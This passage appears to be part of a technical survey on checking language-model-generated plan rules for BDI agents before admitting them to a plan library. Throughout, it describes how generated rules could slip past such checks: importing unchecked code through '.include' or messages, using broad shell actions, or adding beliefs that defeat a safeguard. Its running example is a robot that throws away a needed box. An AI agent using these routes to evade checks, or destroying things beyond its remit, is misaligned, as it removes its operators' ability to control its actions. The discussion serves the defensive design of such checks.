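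A plan can also run forever without using a forbidden action. If obstacles completely surround home, the exploring rule `p3` will never stop raising its own goal. A check could look for this by drawing an arrow from each goal to every goal that its rules can raise, including goals raised by rules that respond to belief changes. If the arrows never form a loop, no rule body has more than *L* steps and no chain of goals is longer than *d*, then a goal takes at most

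*L* + *L*² + … + *L*ᵈ

steps, provided that the interpreter does not retry failed goals.

Banning loops would be too strict for the grid, though. All four replies that Battistini prints contain a loop, and so do his hand-written reference rules, because a robot that cannot see its target has to keep looking. No check can separate harmless loops from endless ones in every case, because no algorithm can decide, for every program in a language with recursion and unlimited memory, whether that program stops.

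A check could instead require a counter. The goal becomes `reach(Obj, N)`, the exploring rule applies only if `N` is a whole number above zero, and its last step is `!reach(Obj, N-1)`. An ordinary program can recognise this pattern in the text. In an agent with reactive generation, the programmer also needs a rule for zero that makes the goal fail outright. Without it, a robot whose counter has reached zero has no applicable rule, which counts as a missing plan under the paper's definition, so the robot would ask the model for another rule.

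Even a library without loops can produce an endless plan in Gwendolen. Dennis distinguishes "perform" goals, which are finished once their plan has run, from "achieve" goals, which the agent replans until it believes they are true. Replanning avoids AgentSpeak's silent failures, but if the only available rule never makes the goal true, the agent will keep applying it.

### Built-in actions that change the library

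Any action that adds rules to the library breaks the guarantee unless the new rules also go through the check. `generate_plan` is such an action, and generated rules may call it, although the prompt that Battistini prints does not list it. Jason's standard library includes `.add_plan` and also `.include`, which imports source code while the agent is running. If `A` contains `.include`, a generated rule that calls it can pass the check and then import unchecked rules.

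Rules can also enter the library through messages. An agent can use Jason's `askHow` message to request another agent's rules for an event, then add them with `.add_plan`. A check inside the plan generation procedure would not cover these rules, so it would be better to put the check where all rules enter the library. The `add` method of Jason's plan library receives each new rule together with its source, normally "self" or the agent that sent it. A check inside this method would cover every route that uses it, but the programmer would have to confirm that no route bypasses it. Gwendolen avoids the problem with messages because it has no default way of handling them. In Dennis's design, each message raises an event, and the programmer's rules determine what happens next.

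Deleting rules cannot break the guarantee, since a smaller library contains no new actions, but it can still do harm. Jason's `.remove_plan` can remove every rule for a goal in one line, as its documentation shows. If a generated rule did this to `tidy`, the robot's next `tidy` goal would have no relevant rule, and the reactive trigger would prompt the model to write a replacement. Reserving `discard` for hand-written rules would at least keep that action out of the replacement.

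Other actions leave the guarantee intact but make it less useful. Jason's `.create_agent` starts a new agent from a code file. The original agent still performs only actions from `A`, but the new one follows whatever rules the file contains. Sending a message can have a similar effect, because a robot that is not allowed to discard anything might ask another robot to do it.

The plan generation procedure could also act on the world directly. As future work, Battistini suggests connecting it to databases, reasoning tools and other services through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI applications to outside sources. If one of those services let the model change something, the model could act while writing the plan, before there was a rule to check. The guarantee would not cover this, because it depends on everything the agent does passing through a rule body.

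### Narrow and general actions

The guarantee is more useful when an action's name reveals more about its effect. The action `move` covers nine small steps on a grid. Suppose the robot also had an action `run(Command)`, which passed a line of text to the operating system's shell. The check would establish that `run` is a known action and that its argument is text. The agent would then provably perform only actions from `A`, yet it could do almost anything its user account allows.

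| Action | What the check establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `move(Dir)` | The robot takes one step on the grid or stays put | When and how often |
| `discard(X)` | The robot throws away an object | Which object, and whether anyone needs it |
| `.include(File)` | The agent loads source code | What the loaded rules do |
| `run(Command)` | The agent runs a shell command | Almost everything the command does |

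Checking the text of a shell command would be harder than checking a plan rule, because the command can start other programs and assemble further commands from stored values. The check works if the programmer accepts only commands from a fixed list and restricts every argument, but each permitted command is then in effect a narrow action of its own.

Narrow actions take more work because each one needs a routine, a table entry and a description for the model, and the programmer has to anticipate what the agent will need. A long list of actions also lengthens the prompt. Battistini warns that performance suffers as an agent's actions, beliefs and plans fill up the prompt, and he provides filters that leave some of them out. The check should still use its own table, since the model can still generate the name of an action that the prompt omits.

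The programmer could replace `discard` with a narrower action, `discard_waste(X)`, whose routine confirms that `X` is waste and fails otherwise. The discard plan would still pass the check with this new action, but the robot would no longer throw away an obstacle that the routine did not recognise as waste. This condition is outside the plan library, unlike the context of the `tidy` rule, so a generated rule could not omit or overwrite it. If the routine consulted the robot's beliefs, however, a rule could still defeat the condition by first adding `waste(X)`. The routine would need evidence that plan rules cannot add or change, such as a direct sensor reading.

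## Checking a plan against the agent's beliefs and existing plans

A rule that uses only known actions with the right arguments can still be useless or harmful in the library. Whether it ever runs depends on the beliefs the agent can acquire, the other rules for the same goal and the order in which the interpreter tries them. Ciatto and colleagues warn that storing generated plans for reuse may bloat the library and create conflicts with the original plans. Their constraint C1 covers only rules with identical triggers and contexts, but an admission check can look for more. The tests for the grid robot below are illustrations, not parts of an existing system.

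### Contexts that can never hold

The model may invent beliefs, so it might propose this rule:

```
+!reach(Obj) : there_is(Obj, Dir) & path_clear(Dir) <- move(Dir).
```

The robot perceives `free(Dir)` but never `path_clear(Dir)`, and no rule adds `path_clear(Dir)` as a belief, so the new rule can never apply. It would still do harm in Battistini's program, which calls the language model only when a goal has no relevant rule, because this rule counts as relevant. If it were the only rule for `reach`, every `reach` goal would fail from then on. The program would also never delete the rule, because the rule's steps would never run and so could not fail.

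A reachability test can find such rules:

```
R := initial beliefs, possible percepts, beliefs that messages may add
repeat until R stops growing:
  for each rule whose non-negated conditions are all in R:
    add to R every belief that the rule's body adds
flag each rule that has a non-negated condition outside R
```

The test ignores deletions and does not check whether two beliefs can hold at the same time, so `R` may be too large. If the programmer's lists of percepts and messages are complete, `R` cannot be too small, and a flagged rule can never apply with the current library. A rule that passes may also never apply, for example if it requires both `free(Dir)` and `obstacle(Dir)`.

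The test has to compare constants as well as names. In Ciatto and colleagues' diagram of the grid, the direction opposite north is labelled `sud`, but their sample beliefs use `south`. A rule with the condition `free(sud)` would never apply to a robot with those beliefs.

Negated conditions have the opposite problem. Here is a version of the discard plan that looks more careful:

```
+!reach(Obj) : there_is(Obj, Dir) & blocked_by(X, Dir) & not valuable(X)
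  <- discard(X); move(Dir).
```

If nothing can add `valuable(X)`, the interpreter treats `not valuable(X)` as true for every object, and the rule behaves exactly like the discard plan. The check should therefore also flag negated conditions on beliefs that nothing can add, because rules with these conditions still run but lack the safeguard they appear to have.

### Contexts that cover too much

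Suppose the model's reply includes a rule for tidying:

```
+!tidy(X) : true <- discard(X).
```

C1 permits this rule alongside the programmer's, because `true` and `waste(X)` are different contexts. A subsumption test compares what the contexts cover. Once the two triggers match, context *C* subsumes context *D* if some substitution θ turns every condition in *C* into a condition in *D*:

*Cθ* ⊆ *D*

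*C* then holds whenever *D* holds. The test may rename a variable that occurs only in negated conditions, but it must not replace the variable with a constant or merge it with another variable. For example, `not there_is(Obj, D)` means that the object is in no direction at all, so the test must not replace `D` with `north`.

The context `true` has no conditions, so it subsumes `waste(X)` and every other context. The new rule therefore applies in all the programmer's cases and in all those the programmer excluded.

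The discard plan is narrower than an existing rule. Its context is `there_is(Obj, Dir) & blocked_by(X, Dir)`, and the moving rule for `reach` requires only `there_is(Obj, Dir)`. The moving rule therefore applies whenever the discard plan does. If the interpreter takes the first applicable rule, the place of insertion decides which one runs:

| New rule | Inserted before the existing rules | Inserted after them |
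|---|---|---|
| The discard plan | Runs whenever something blocks the way to an object in view | Runs only if the moving rule fails and the interpreter tries another |
| `tidy` with the context `true` | Runs in every case, so the programmer's rule never does | Runs whenever the robot does not believe the object to be waste |

Inserting new rules last keeps them from displacing the programmer's rules, but the robot would still discard a box that the programmer's `tidy` rule was meant to spare. It might also discard an obstacle, since moving into a blocked cell fails and Jason can then try the next applicable rule.

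A stricter policy would admit a generated rule for one of the programmer's goals only if a hand-written rule's context subsumes the new rule's context. This would reject the `tidy` rule above. If the moving rule is hand-written, however, the discard plan passes, because its context is a special case of one the programmer already covered. The policy misses the fault because it compares only contexts, and the fault is in the plan's body.

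Subsumption also misses some overlaps. On this grid, `free(Dir)` and `not obstacle(Dir)` may be equivalent, but the test treats them as unrelated unless the programmer states the connection.

### Deriving a context from the steps

An agent can compute a plan's context instead of testing the one that came with it. Meneguzzi and Luck (2009) did this in *Leveraging New Plans in AgentSpeak(PL)* for an AgentSpeak interpreter that calls a classical planner when no stored plan applies. The planner assembles existing rules into a longer plan, which the agent then stores. The agent inserts new plans ahead of the rule that calls the planner, because that rule has the context `true` and any plan behind it would never run.

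The stored plan's context would be too narrow if it included every belief the agent held at the time. A plan for driving the car to work, for example, would also require fuel in the motorcycle. If the context included only the conditions for the first step, it would be too wide, and the plan might start and then fail halfway.

Meneguzzi and Luck's algorithm works backwards from the last step. Any condition that a step needs must either come from an earlier step or have been true from the start, and the context collects the conditions of the latter kind. In their example, an agent moves part `p1` from processing unit `u1` to `u2`, processes it there, and moves it on to `u3`. The opening move needs the part on `u1` and needs `u2` to be empty. Processing needs the part on `u2`, which the opening move has arranged. The last move also needs `u3` to be empty, and no earlier step empties it. The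 minimal context is therefore

```
over(p1, u1) & empty(u2) & empty(u3)
```

If this context holds when the agent adopts the plan, the plan will succeed unless something outside it interferes. This guarantee depends on the planner having found a working sequence of steps. A language model might write a step that undoes a condition required by a later step, and collecting the unmet conditions would not reveal this.

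Applying the same method to the grid robot requires an action model, which states what each action requires and changes. Suppose `discard(X)` requires `X` to be in a neighbouring cell and leaves that cell free, and `move(Dir)` requires a free cell. The derived context for the discard plan's two steps is then only `blocked_by(X, Dir)`. It does not include `waste(X)`, because the robot can physically discard anything.

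Meneguzzi and Luck's planner builds plans from hand-written rules and treats each rule's context as a precondition. It could therefore use `!tidy(X)` to clear the way, but not `discard(X)` directly, and `waste(X)` would carry over into the new plan's context. The programmer would have to write the consequences of tidying into the `tidy` rule, because the planner takes a rule's effects from the beliefs that its body adds or deletes.

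### Duplicates and a growing library

Meneguzzi and Luck warn that many rules with the same trigger can slow an agent's response, but a growing library saved time in their experiment. Agents controlled simulated production cells that received between 10 and 100 parts of three types. An agent that stored its plans did most of its planning early, and its running time approached that of an agent with a complete hand-written library. An agent that made a new plan for every part remained much slower.

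The same few plans stayed useful because there were only three types of part. A language model that names `home` in its rules, as DeepSeek V3 did, would add another set of rules for each new target. Meneguzzi and Luck's implementation has a similar weakness. It treats the goals of achieving `[a, b]` and `[b, a]` as different, so it can store two plans when one would be enough.

A subsumption check can find the simplest duplicates. If two rules have matching triggers and the same body after renaming variables, and the existing rule's context subsumes the new rule's, the new rule adds nothing. Rules with different bodies may also be duplicates, but a check can recognise them only by comparing their effects.

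In *A Framework for Plan Library Evolution in BDI Agent Systems*, Xu, Bauters and colleagues define a plan as replaceable by a set of other plans if there is at least one situation in which all of them apply, and if the effects of the others guarantee its effects. Under their framework, an agent may delete plans that it rarely uses or that often fail, such as a plan for turning a door handle after a button has replaced the handle, but only if other plans can replace the deleted plans.

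This definition is too loose for vetting. The moving rule and the discard plan both apply when an obstacle blocks an object in view, and both bring the robot to the object. The discard plan also removes the obstacle, so its effects include those of the moving rule. Under the definition, the discard plan can therefore replace the moving rule, and an agent could delete the moving rule even though the discard plan does not work when the way is clear. A safer admission check would require the existing rule to cover every situation in which the new one applies and to have exactly the same effects, including side effects.

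One of Xu and colleagues' postulates requires every new plan to enter the library, and they do not propose their framework as a filter. They prove that adding a plan never reduces the number of goals the agent can respond to or the number of alternatives it has for them. By those measures, the discard plan is an improvement. Another postulate requires the resulting library to be the same regardless of the order in which plans are added. That holds for an unordered set of rules, but two Jason agents with the same rules in a different order can behave differently.

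### Conflicts with running intentions

Suppose the robot is on its way to a box, with the goal `reach(box)`, when it also acquires the goal `reach(home)`. The box stands between the robot and home, so the discard plan throws the box away. The robot gets home but can no longer reach the box. With the exploring rule in its library, it will search the grid for the box indefinitely.

To find such conflicts, a check can compare the conditions on which each running intention still depends with what the new rule can destroy. The robot's first intention requires the box to exist, and `discard(X)` destroys `X`, which could be the box. Until `X` has a value, the check can report only a possible conflict. A strict check would have to reject every rule that might discard something the robot is looking for. The robot will also adopt other intentions after the rule enters the library, so this test is more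 useful at selection, when the obstacle and the current intentions are both known.

van Riemsdijk and Dastani, in *Plan Generation and Plan Execution in Agent Programming*, make the absence of conflict a condition for adopting a plan. In their formal model, the agent replaces each subgoal with the body of a matching rule until only basic actions remain, and it does this before executing anything. It adds a plan to its set only if the plan is "coherent" with those already there. Their example of a plan with a subgoal is to take the bus into town, buy a birthday cake and eat it. Until the agent has worked out how to buy the cake, it is hard to tell whether the plan will compete with others for the same resources.

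The order in which the robot adopts plans affects what it must refuse later. If it has already adopted a plan for reaching the box, it must refuse to discard the box on the way home. If it has adopted the plan for getting home first, it must refuse to go looking for the box. Coherence gives no reason to prefer either outcome, so the programmer would have to rank the goals separately.

Applying this model to generated rules raises two difficulties. van Riemsdijk and Dastani assume that expanding the subgoals always ends, but the robot's exploring rule contains its own goal, so it would expand forever. They also take the coherence test as given and refer to work by Thangarajah and others on detecting conflicts. A BDI programmer would still have to specify which actions interfere with which.

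### Replacing part of a plan

An agent can avoid some of these problems by changing an existing plan instead of adding another. In *Plan Library Reconfigurability in BDI Agents*, Cardoso, Dennis and Fisher extended Gwendolen so that an agent can replace an action that has stopped working. Each action and plan has stated preconditions and postconditions. The revised plan keeps the original trigger and context, so it can't apply to new situations. Its new body must achieve the original postconditions whenever the original preconditions hold.

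In one experiment, a simulated Mars rover can no longer use the route from waypoint 1 to waypoint 2. A planner finds a detour through waypoint 3, and the agent inserts it into all three mission plans. One mission starts at waypoint 3, so the rover now drives to waypoint 1, back to waypoint 3 and on to waypoint 2. The repaired plan meets its specification but contains a pointless trip.

The specification doesn't have to list every effect. Cardoso and colleagues leave the rover's final position out of one plan's postconditions because the programmer cares only that the rover has transmitted its data. Omitting effects makes repairs easier, but it also allows side effects. Suppose a plan for `reach` has the preconditions `there_is(Obj, Dir)` and `blocked_by(X, Dir)`, and its only postcondition is that the robot is at the object. The discard plan's body then counts as a valid replacement. To exclude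 it, the programmer would have to add a postcondition that `X` is still there.

The definition of a valid replacement also assumes that nothing else changes the environment and that the agent does not interleave the plan with others, so it does not cover the robot that discards the box it was looking for. Cardoso and colleagues schedule repairs for an offline period, such as the Martian night, when a model checker could re-examine the changed plans, but a robot that requests a rule in the middle of a task has less time for such a check.

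### When a language model evaluates the context

All of these tests depend on the interpreter evaluating contexts by matching symbols. *BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments* (Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso, 2024) describes NatBDI, an agent architecture that instead uses English sentences for its beliefs and plans. For example, a plan for getting a metal pot applies if "you are in the kitchen" and "you see the cupboard closed". The agent splits each description of its surroundings into sentences and stores them as beliefs. A language model then judges whether one sentence follows from another, a task called natural-language inference.

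Let *B* be the set of beliefs and *C* the set of conditions in a context. The context holds if every condition follows from at least one belief:

*B* ⊨ *C* if and only if, for every *c* in *C*, there is a *b* in *B* such that nli(*c*, *b*) is true

In NatBDI, the belief "this room is called the kitchen" supports the condition "you are in the kitchen", though a symbolic interpreter would find no match. If the model classifies a belief as contradicting the condition or leaving it open, NatBDI counts that belief as no support. NatBDI checks the condition against one belief at a time, so a condition that follows only from two beliefs together may fail.

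Ichida and colleagues tested the agent in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of elementary-school science. They kept the hand-written plans the same and changed only the inference model:

| Inference model | Accuracy on a standard inference test | Score for finding a non-living thing | Score for melting a substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 82.2% | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| BERT | 84.6% | 0.84 | 0.33 |
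| RoBERTa | 90.8% | 0.98 | 0.67 |

The melting task had only nine variations, so its scores are imprecise, but the same library performed very differently depending on how accurately the model evaluated the plans' contexts. Ichida and colleagues attribute the lower scores to wrong inferences, which made the agent select irrelevant plans or stop because it found no applicable one. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes than these small, old ones, but a symbolic check on the plan's text could not rule such mistakes out.

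In NatBDI, subsumption can be checked without the model's judgement only when one context contains all the sentences of another plus some more. The shorter context then holds whenever the longer one does, provided that the model always gives the same answer for the same pair of sentences. If the contexts are worded differently, the model would have to compare them. The model might also wrongly decide that "the box is beside the waste bin" supports "the box is waste", which would be a problem for a robot that may discard only waste.

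When no plan applies, NatBDI chooses one action at a time using a policy it learned by trial and error. These actions do not come from the plan library, so admission checks do not cover them. The guarantee that an agent performs only listed actions would hold for this policy only if the programmer restricted its choices to the same list.

### Beliefs that come from conversation

Even an interpreter that evaluates every context correctly can act on a false belief. In *Let Me Talk to You!*, Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando present ChatBDI, a framework that lets people change Jason agents' beliefs by talking to them. ChatBDI is part of VEsNA, a framework that Gatti describes for giving Jason agents bodies in three-dimensional virtual worlds.

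ChatBDI first sends each agent extra rules, in "tell-how" messages, that let it report its beliefs and plans and respond to messages it cannot process. These rules enter the library at run time without changing the agent's source code or passing through the plan generation procedure, though a language model does not write them. Gatti and colleagues acknowledge that this may raise security concerns and suggest access control for stricter settings. They also plan to let users teach agents new plans in ordinary language, which would let model-written rules enter the library the same way.

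When a user types a sentence, ChatBDI looks for the closest match among the agent's beliefs, triggers and other known expressions. If nothing is close enough, it reports that it found no match. Otherwise, a language model fills in the content of a message and classifies it as telling the agent something, asking a question or requesting an action. A "tell" message adds a belief labelled with the sender to the agent.

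Gatti and colleagues tested the translation in ten domains, using small models that ran on a laptop. On average, the models identified the message type correctly 63.6% of the time, produced exactly the right content 25.2% of the time, and got both right 17.5% of the time. The best model for each part scored over 90% for the type and 45% for the content. Some content errors were only wrong capitals or quotation marks, which ordinary software could repair.

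Errors in the type of message are more dangerous for the robot. Gatti and colleagues report a sentence containing the word "tell" that should have become a question but did not. If a user typed "Tell me whether the box is waste" and ChatBDI made the same mistake, the robot could acquire the belief `waste(box)`. If the user then asked it to tidy the box, the robot would discard the box under the programmer's own rule, which should pass any admission check. The threshold for a close match would not help, because the sentence closely matches a belief the robot knows. The robot would also discard the box if the user wrongly stated that it was waste and ChatBDI translated the statement perfectly.

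The programmer can reduce this risk by requiring the belief to come from perception:

```
+!tidy(X) : waste(X)[source(percept)] <- discard(X).
```

An admission check can also reject generated rules that add `waste` beliefs, and the agent's filter for incoming messages can refuse such beliefs from other senders. With both checks in place, the decision to discard depends on the robot's sensors and the software that interprets them. If the camera system labels a sealed parcel as an empty carton, the robot will still throw it away.

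## Checking whether a plan achieves its goal

A plan rule can use known actions, apply in sensible situations and fit in with the rest of the library, yet still fail to achieve its goal. Before a plan runs, an effect check tests whether it can be executed and reaches its goal. The check predicts what each step will do using an action model, a formal statement of when each action can be executed and what it changes.

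### When a plan is valid

Meneguzzi, Fraga Pereira and Oren (2025), in *Generalised BDI Planning*, give the usual definition. A state *S* is the set of facts that are true at one moment, and any fact outside the set counts as false. Every action *a* comes with three sets of facts: its preconditions, pre(*a*); the facts it makes true, add(*a*); and the facts it makes false, del(*a*). The action is applicable in *S* if all its preconditions are in *S*, and executing it then produces the state

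*S*′ = (*S* ∪ add(*a*)) \ del(*a*)

A plan is valid for a given starting state and goal if each action is applicable in the state it is executed in and everything in the goal is true in the final state. VAL, the standard validation program for PDDL, checks this step by step and reports the first step that fails, along with its unmet preconditions.

Whether a plan achieves its goal can depend on the order in which an action's effects are applied. In *A Practical Operational Semantics for Classical Planning in BDI Agents* (2024), Xu, Lumley and colleagues delete facts before adding new ones. The grid robot's `move(here)` deletes and adds the same fact, the robot's current cell, so with their order the robot stays where it is. If the deletion comes last, the robot is in no cell, and every later `move` is inapplicable.

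Their planning problem also treats an inapplicable action as one that changes nothing. Read literally, this would allow a solution to include a move into an obstacle, as long as the robot ended in the right place. The agent's interpreter would get stuck at the blocked step, so an effect check should reject the plan there.

### The discard plan, state by state

Here is an invented action model for the grid robot's two main actions:

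```
discard(X)   requires  in(robot, C), in(X, D), neighbours(C, D)
             deletes   in(X, D)
             adds      free(D)

move(Dir)    requires  in(robot, C), leads(C, Dir, D), free(D)
             deletes   in(robot, C)
             adds      in(robot, D)
```

`C` and `D` stand for cells, and `free(D)` means that no object is in cell `D`. Suppose the robot is in cell `c1` and home is the next cell to the north, `c2`, which contains a box. The goal is `in(robot, c2)`.

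| State | Relevant facts | Next step | Applicable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s*₀ | `in(robot, c1)`, `in(box, c2)` | `discard(box)` | Yes, the box is in a neighbouring cell |
| *s*₁ | `in(robot, c1)`, `free(c2)` | `move(north)` | Yes, `c2` is free |
| *s*₂ | `in(robot, c2)`, `free(c2)` | None | The goal is true |

The discard plan is valid, but the programmer's own moving rule is not valid in this state, because its only step is `move(north)` and the cell is not free. An effect check would therefore accept the harmful discard plan here and reject the harmless moving rule.

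The programmer could protect the box by extending the goal to `in(robot, c2) & intact(box)` and adding `intact(X)` to the facts that `discard(X)` deletes. The plan then fails the check because its last state lacks `intact(box)`. Without the second change, a box that was intact at the start would still count as intact after the robot threw it away, because an action changes only the facts on its lists. Other goals need the same protection, which the programmer could state more generally as "every object that is not waste is intact".

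Alternatively, the programmer could add `waste(X)` to the requirements of `discard(X)`. The discard plan would then fail at its first step unless the box was waste, and any other plan that discarded something useful would fail too. This is less work, but it misdescribes the robot, which can physically discard anything. Anyone who later used the action model to work out what damage the robot might do by accident would get the wrong answer.

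As with the earlier checks, a generated rule must not be able to meet this requirement by adding the belief `waste(X)` itself. Xu and colleagues start planning from the agent's current beliefs. If an effect check also starts from those beliefs, only the starting state and the effects of actions should determine whether something is waste.

### From a sequence to a rule

VAL checks one sequence of actions from one starting state, but a plan rule has variables and applies wherever its context holds. On Battistini's five-by-five grid, there are 144 ways to place the robot and a target in neighbouring cells. Each of the other 23 cells may be free or blocked, so the discard plan has about 1.2 billion starting states.

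A program doesn't have to go through all 1.2 billion states. It can use Meneguzzi and Luck's backward calculation to derive the conditions that a fixed sequence of actions needs. If the rule's context guarantees those conditions, and no step destroys something that a later step requires, the plan works from every one of the states, but only in the action model. If two boxes stand in the same cell, discarding one does not free the cell, but the action model above adds `free(D)` anyway. The check would therefore approve the discard plan for this case too, and the robot would throw away a box and then fail to move.

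Subgoals are harder to check because a step such as `!tidy(X)` has no entry in the action model, since its effects depend on which rule the interpreter picks. A body with five subgoals and three possible rules for each can expand into 243 different sequences, and those rules may contain further subgoals. The exploring rule raises its own goal again, so it can expand into sequences of any length. Some of the rules for these subgoals may not exist yet.

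The programmer can get around this by stating what must be true whenever a goal is finished. For `reach(Obj)`, the robot must be in the object's cell. The check can then examine each rule separately, assuming that every subgoal achieves its stated condition. It must also verify that each new rule for a subgoal achieves that condition, so the rules can arrive in any order, as with the vocabulary check. The statements also have to list everything a subgoal may change. If tidying might take the robot to another cell, the check can no longer assume that a `move(north)` after it starts from `c1`.

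The exploring rule passes this test, because its last step is `!reach(Obj)` and that subgoal promises the right result. Unfortunately, so does this rule:

```
+!reach(Obj) : true <- !reach(Obj).
```

The method shows that a plan achieves its goal if the plan ends. A separate argument, such as one based on a counter that decreases to zero, has to show that the plan ends.

Meneguzzi and colleagues separate the same two kinds of failure. Their agent, GePetto, uses "generalised plans" instead of a library of plan rules. These are small programs with loops and conditional jumps that solve several related planning problems. Such a program can stop in a state where the goal is false, or it can run forever. They suggest detecting an endless run by looking for a repeated program state: the same facts, the same line of the program and the same values in its loop variables. If nothing outside the program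 changes and every action has one definite outcome, a program that repeats a state will loop forever. The grid robot's exploring rule chooses a free direction at random, so returning to a familiar cell doesn't show that the robot will loop forever, because its next choice may be different.

### Why BDI programs seldom have an action model

A BDI agent can run without an action model, and many programmers never write one. Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Cognitive Agents* that hand-written plans make implicit assumptions about what their actions do. For example, a programmer who uses `move(north)` knows that it needs a free cell and writes the rest of the plan accordingly. Xu and colleagues found that in Jason this knowledge is typically in the Java code that simulates the environment or connects the agent to it. A planner cannot use that code directly, so they added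 a structured format in which programmers list each action's precondition and effects.

Some BDI languages do include descriptions of an action's preconditions and effects. Stringer and colleagues name GOAL, 2APL and a version of Gwendolen. In many of these languages, the interpreter tests the preconditions before executing the action, then updates the agent's beliefs from the stated effects without checking what happened, so an error in the stated effects becomes an error in the agent's beliefs. Gwendolen instead compares the stated effects with what the agent perceives afterwards and records whether the action worked.

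Beliefs such as `there_is(home, north)` give directions relative to the grid robot, so a single step can change all of them and bring cells into view that the robot has never seen. The action model above avoids this problem by using fixed cells, but it then requires a map. A robot searching for home because it doesn't know where home is has no such map, so an effect check cannot predict where its search will lead.

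An action model can also go out of date. In Stringer and colleagues' example, a patrolling robot has the action `move(0, 1)`, which should take it from waypoint 0 to waypoint 1. An obstacle appears on the route, and the robot's attempts to steer round it keep ending at waypoint 3. The agent logs the last five executions. After four failures, it changes the action's description to say that `move(0, 1)` leads to waypoint 3, and repairs the plans that used the action. If the failures have different outcomes, the agent gives more weight to recent ones. For example, if the robot ends at waypoint 3 twice and then stays at waypoint 0 twice, waypoint 3 scores 3 and waypoint 0 scores 7, so the new description says that the action changes nothing.

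An agent that admits plans based on an effect check would need a similar routine, because each approval holds only for the action model in use at the time. Whenever an action's description changes, the agent should recheck every plan that contains that action.

### Plans from a classical planner

A classical planner takes an action model, a starting state and a goal, and searches for a valid plan. If the planner works properly, checking the plan's effects with the same action model will reveal no errors.

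AgentSpeak(PL), the interpreter that Meneguzzi and Luck built, takes its action model from the contexts and belief changes of the hand-written rules. The programmer expresses a goal as a list of beliefs that should all hold at once, and the new rule's body calls the hand-written rules that the planner chose, in order, each as a subgoal. The planner can therefore guarantee only that the agent will end up with the right beliefs. Their example of a rule for moving an object from `A` to `B` just deletes the belief that the object is at `A` and adds the belief that it is at `B`, so the programmer has to make sure that the object has moved as well.

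Xu and colleagues let agents in Jason and MCAPL, the framework that includes Gwendolen, call a planner when an action's precondition is false, when no rule applies to a goal, or when a rule explicitly asks for a plan. The agent adds the resulting actions to the running intention instead of storing them as a new rule. Xu and colleagues prove that an agent in the middle of a planning call always has at least one transition available, whether or not the planner finds a plan, so the call cannot leave it stuck. They also measured how long the agent takes to exchange information with the planner, excluding the planner's own search. Writing out a problem with up to 1,000 beliefs took less than 35 milliseconds, and importing a plan of up to 100 steps took about one millisecond.

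None of this makes the plans harmless. When no rule applies to a goal, the Jason version takes the first relevant rule and asks the planner to make its context true. Suppose someone asks the grid robot to tidy a box that is not waste. The relevant rule is the programmer's `tidy` rule, whose context is `waste(box)`, so the planner's task is to turn the box into waste. If the robot had an action `crush(X)` with that effect, the planner would return `crush(box)`. The robot would crush the box and then discard it under the programmer's `tidy` rule, and every step would be correct according to the action model.

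A classical planner would also produce the discard plan. In the example with cells `c1` and `c2`, only `discard` can free a cell, so every valid plan for getting home throws the box away. Using a planner therefore prevents this no better than checking a language model's plan with VAL. However, a planner doesn't need a second program to check its plans, and if its search is exhaustive, it can establish that no plan exists.

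### LLM-Modulo

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, split verification in the LLM-Modulo loop among several "critics". Each critic checks the language model's candidate plan, which another component first translates into the critic's format if necessary. Hard critics test correctness, for example by running VAL or checking timing and resources. Soft critics judge style and may themselves be language models. A critic's feedback can be a bare rejection, one error, a complete list of errors or a suggestion for a better step. A controller combines the critics' objections into a new prompt, and the loop repeats until the plan passes every hard critic.

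People take part only outside this loop. An expert helps write the action model once for each domain, and the user clarifies each problem before the language model starts on it.

The accepted plans are as reliable as the hard critics, but the language model must eventually generate a valid plan for them to accept. In the experiments that Kambhampati and colleagues describe, feedback from VAL raised the success rate on a block-stacking problem to 82% within 15 rounds, and to 70% on a logistics problem. When they disguised the names of the actions and objects in the blocks problem, the success rate reached only about 10%. They advise against using the language model as its own hard critic. In their tests on colouring graphs, GPT-4 did worse when it checked its own answers, because it rejected correct ones and replaced them.

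Anyone who has an action model could run a classical planner instead of using this framework. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient on problems it can handle. They answer that planners restrict how a problem can be stated, while a collection of critics can cover anything someone is able to test. This suits a BDI agent, whose requirements may include things that no single planner represents. Comparing the process to NASA mission planning, they say each critic can at best issue a "no objection" certificate for its own concern. The discard plan gets such a certificate from VAL, so the loop ends after one round. A soft critic might flag the box, but the framework requires approval only from the hard critics.

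A second difficulty is that someone has to write the critics. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) acknowledges that sound verifiers are infeasible for tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, and that without them it is easier to mistake a language model for a reasonable critic. "Don't throw away things that people still need" is an example of such knowledge. A language model can draft the action model, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that PDDL written by language models was semantically correct in only 24.8% to 34.2% of cases on one benchmark.

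The claim that language models can't plan has held up less well than the design. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new planning tasks in eight domains and gave the language models the full PDDL. Gemini 3.1 Pro found valid plans for 245 of them and GPT-5 for 205, while GPT-3.5 solved none. The best classical planner solved 234, with half an hour and one processor core per task. Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps.

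These results weaken the original reason for LLM-Modulo, but a checker is still needed. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 tasks and did poorly in some domains, solving 16 of 45 planetary rover tasks where the three planners solved between 28 and 34. Corrêa and colleagues could count successes only because VAL checked every plan, and they note that a language model cannot itself guarantee a valid one. When they replaced all the names with random strings, GPT-5's total of solved tasks fell to 152 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's to 231, so the models had relied to some extent on what the names suggested, which an effect check does not do.

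### What goes wrong in unchecked plans

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, by Oriol Miro-Lopez-Feliu and others, breaks down which faults a check would catch, which success rates alone don't show. The team wrote 50 tasks, each with its own hidden PDDL model, in five domains, including assigning hospital beds and distributing traffic over servers. Ten of the tasks had no solution.

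The study comprised 1,800 episodes. In the 1,200 offline episodes, the model had to submit a complete plan or declare the task impossible. In the 600 online episodes, it acted one step at a time and could inspect the current state at any time, but an inapplicable action ended the episode. The four models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The team chose models without training for long reasoning because the prompting methods under test were designed for such models. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about the models that Corrêa and colleagues tested, and weaker still about later ones.

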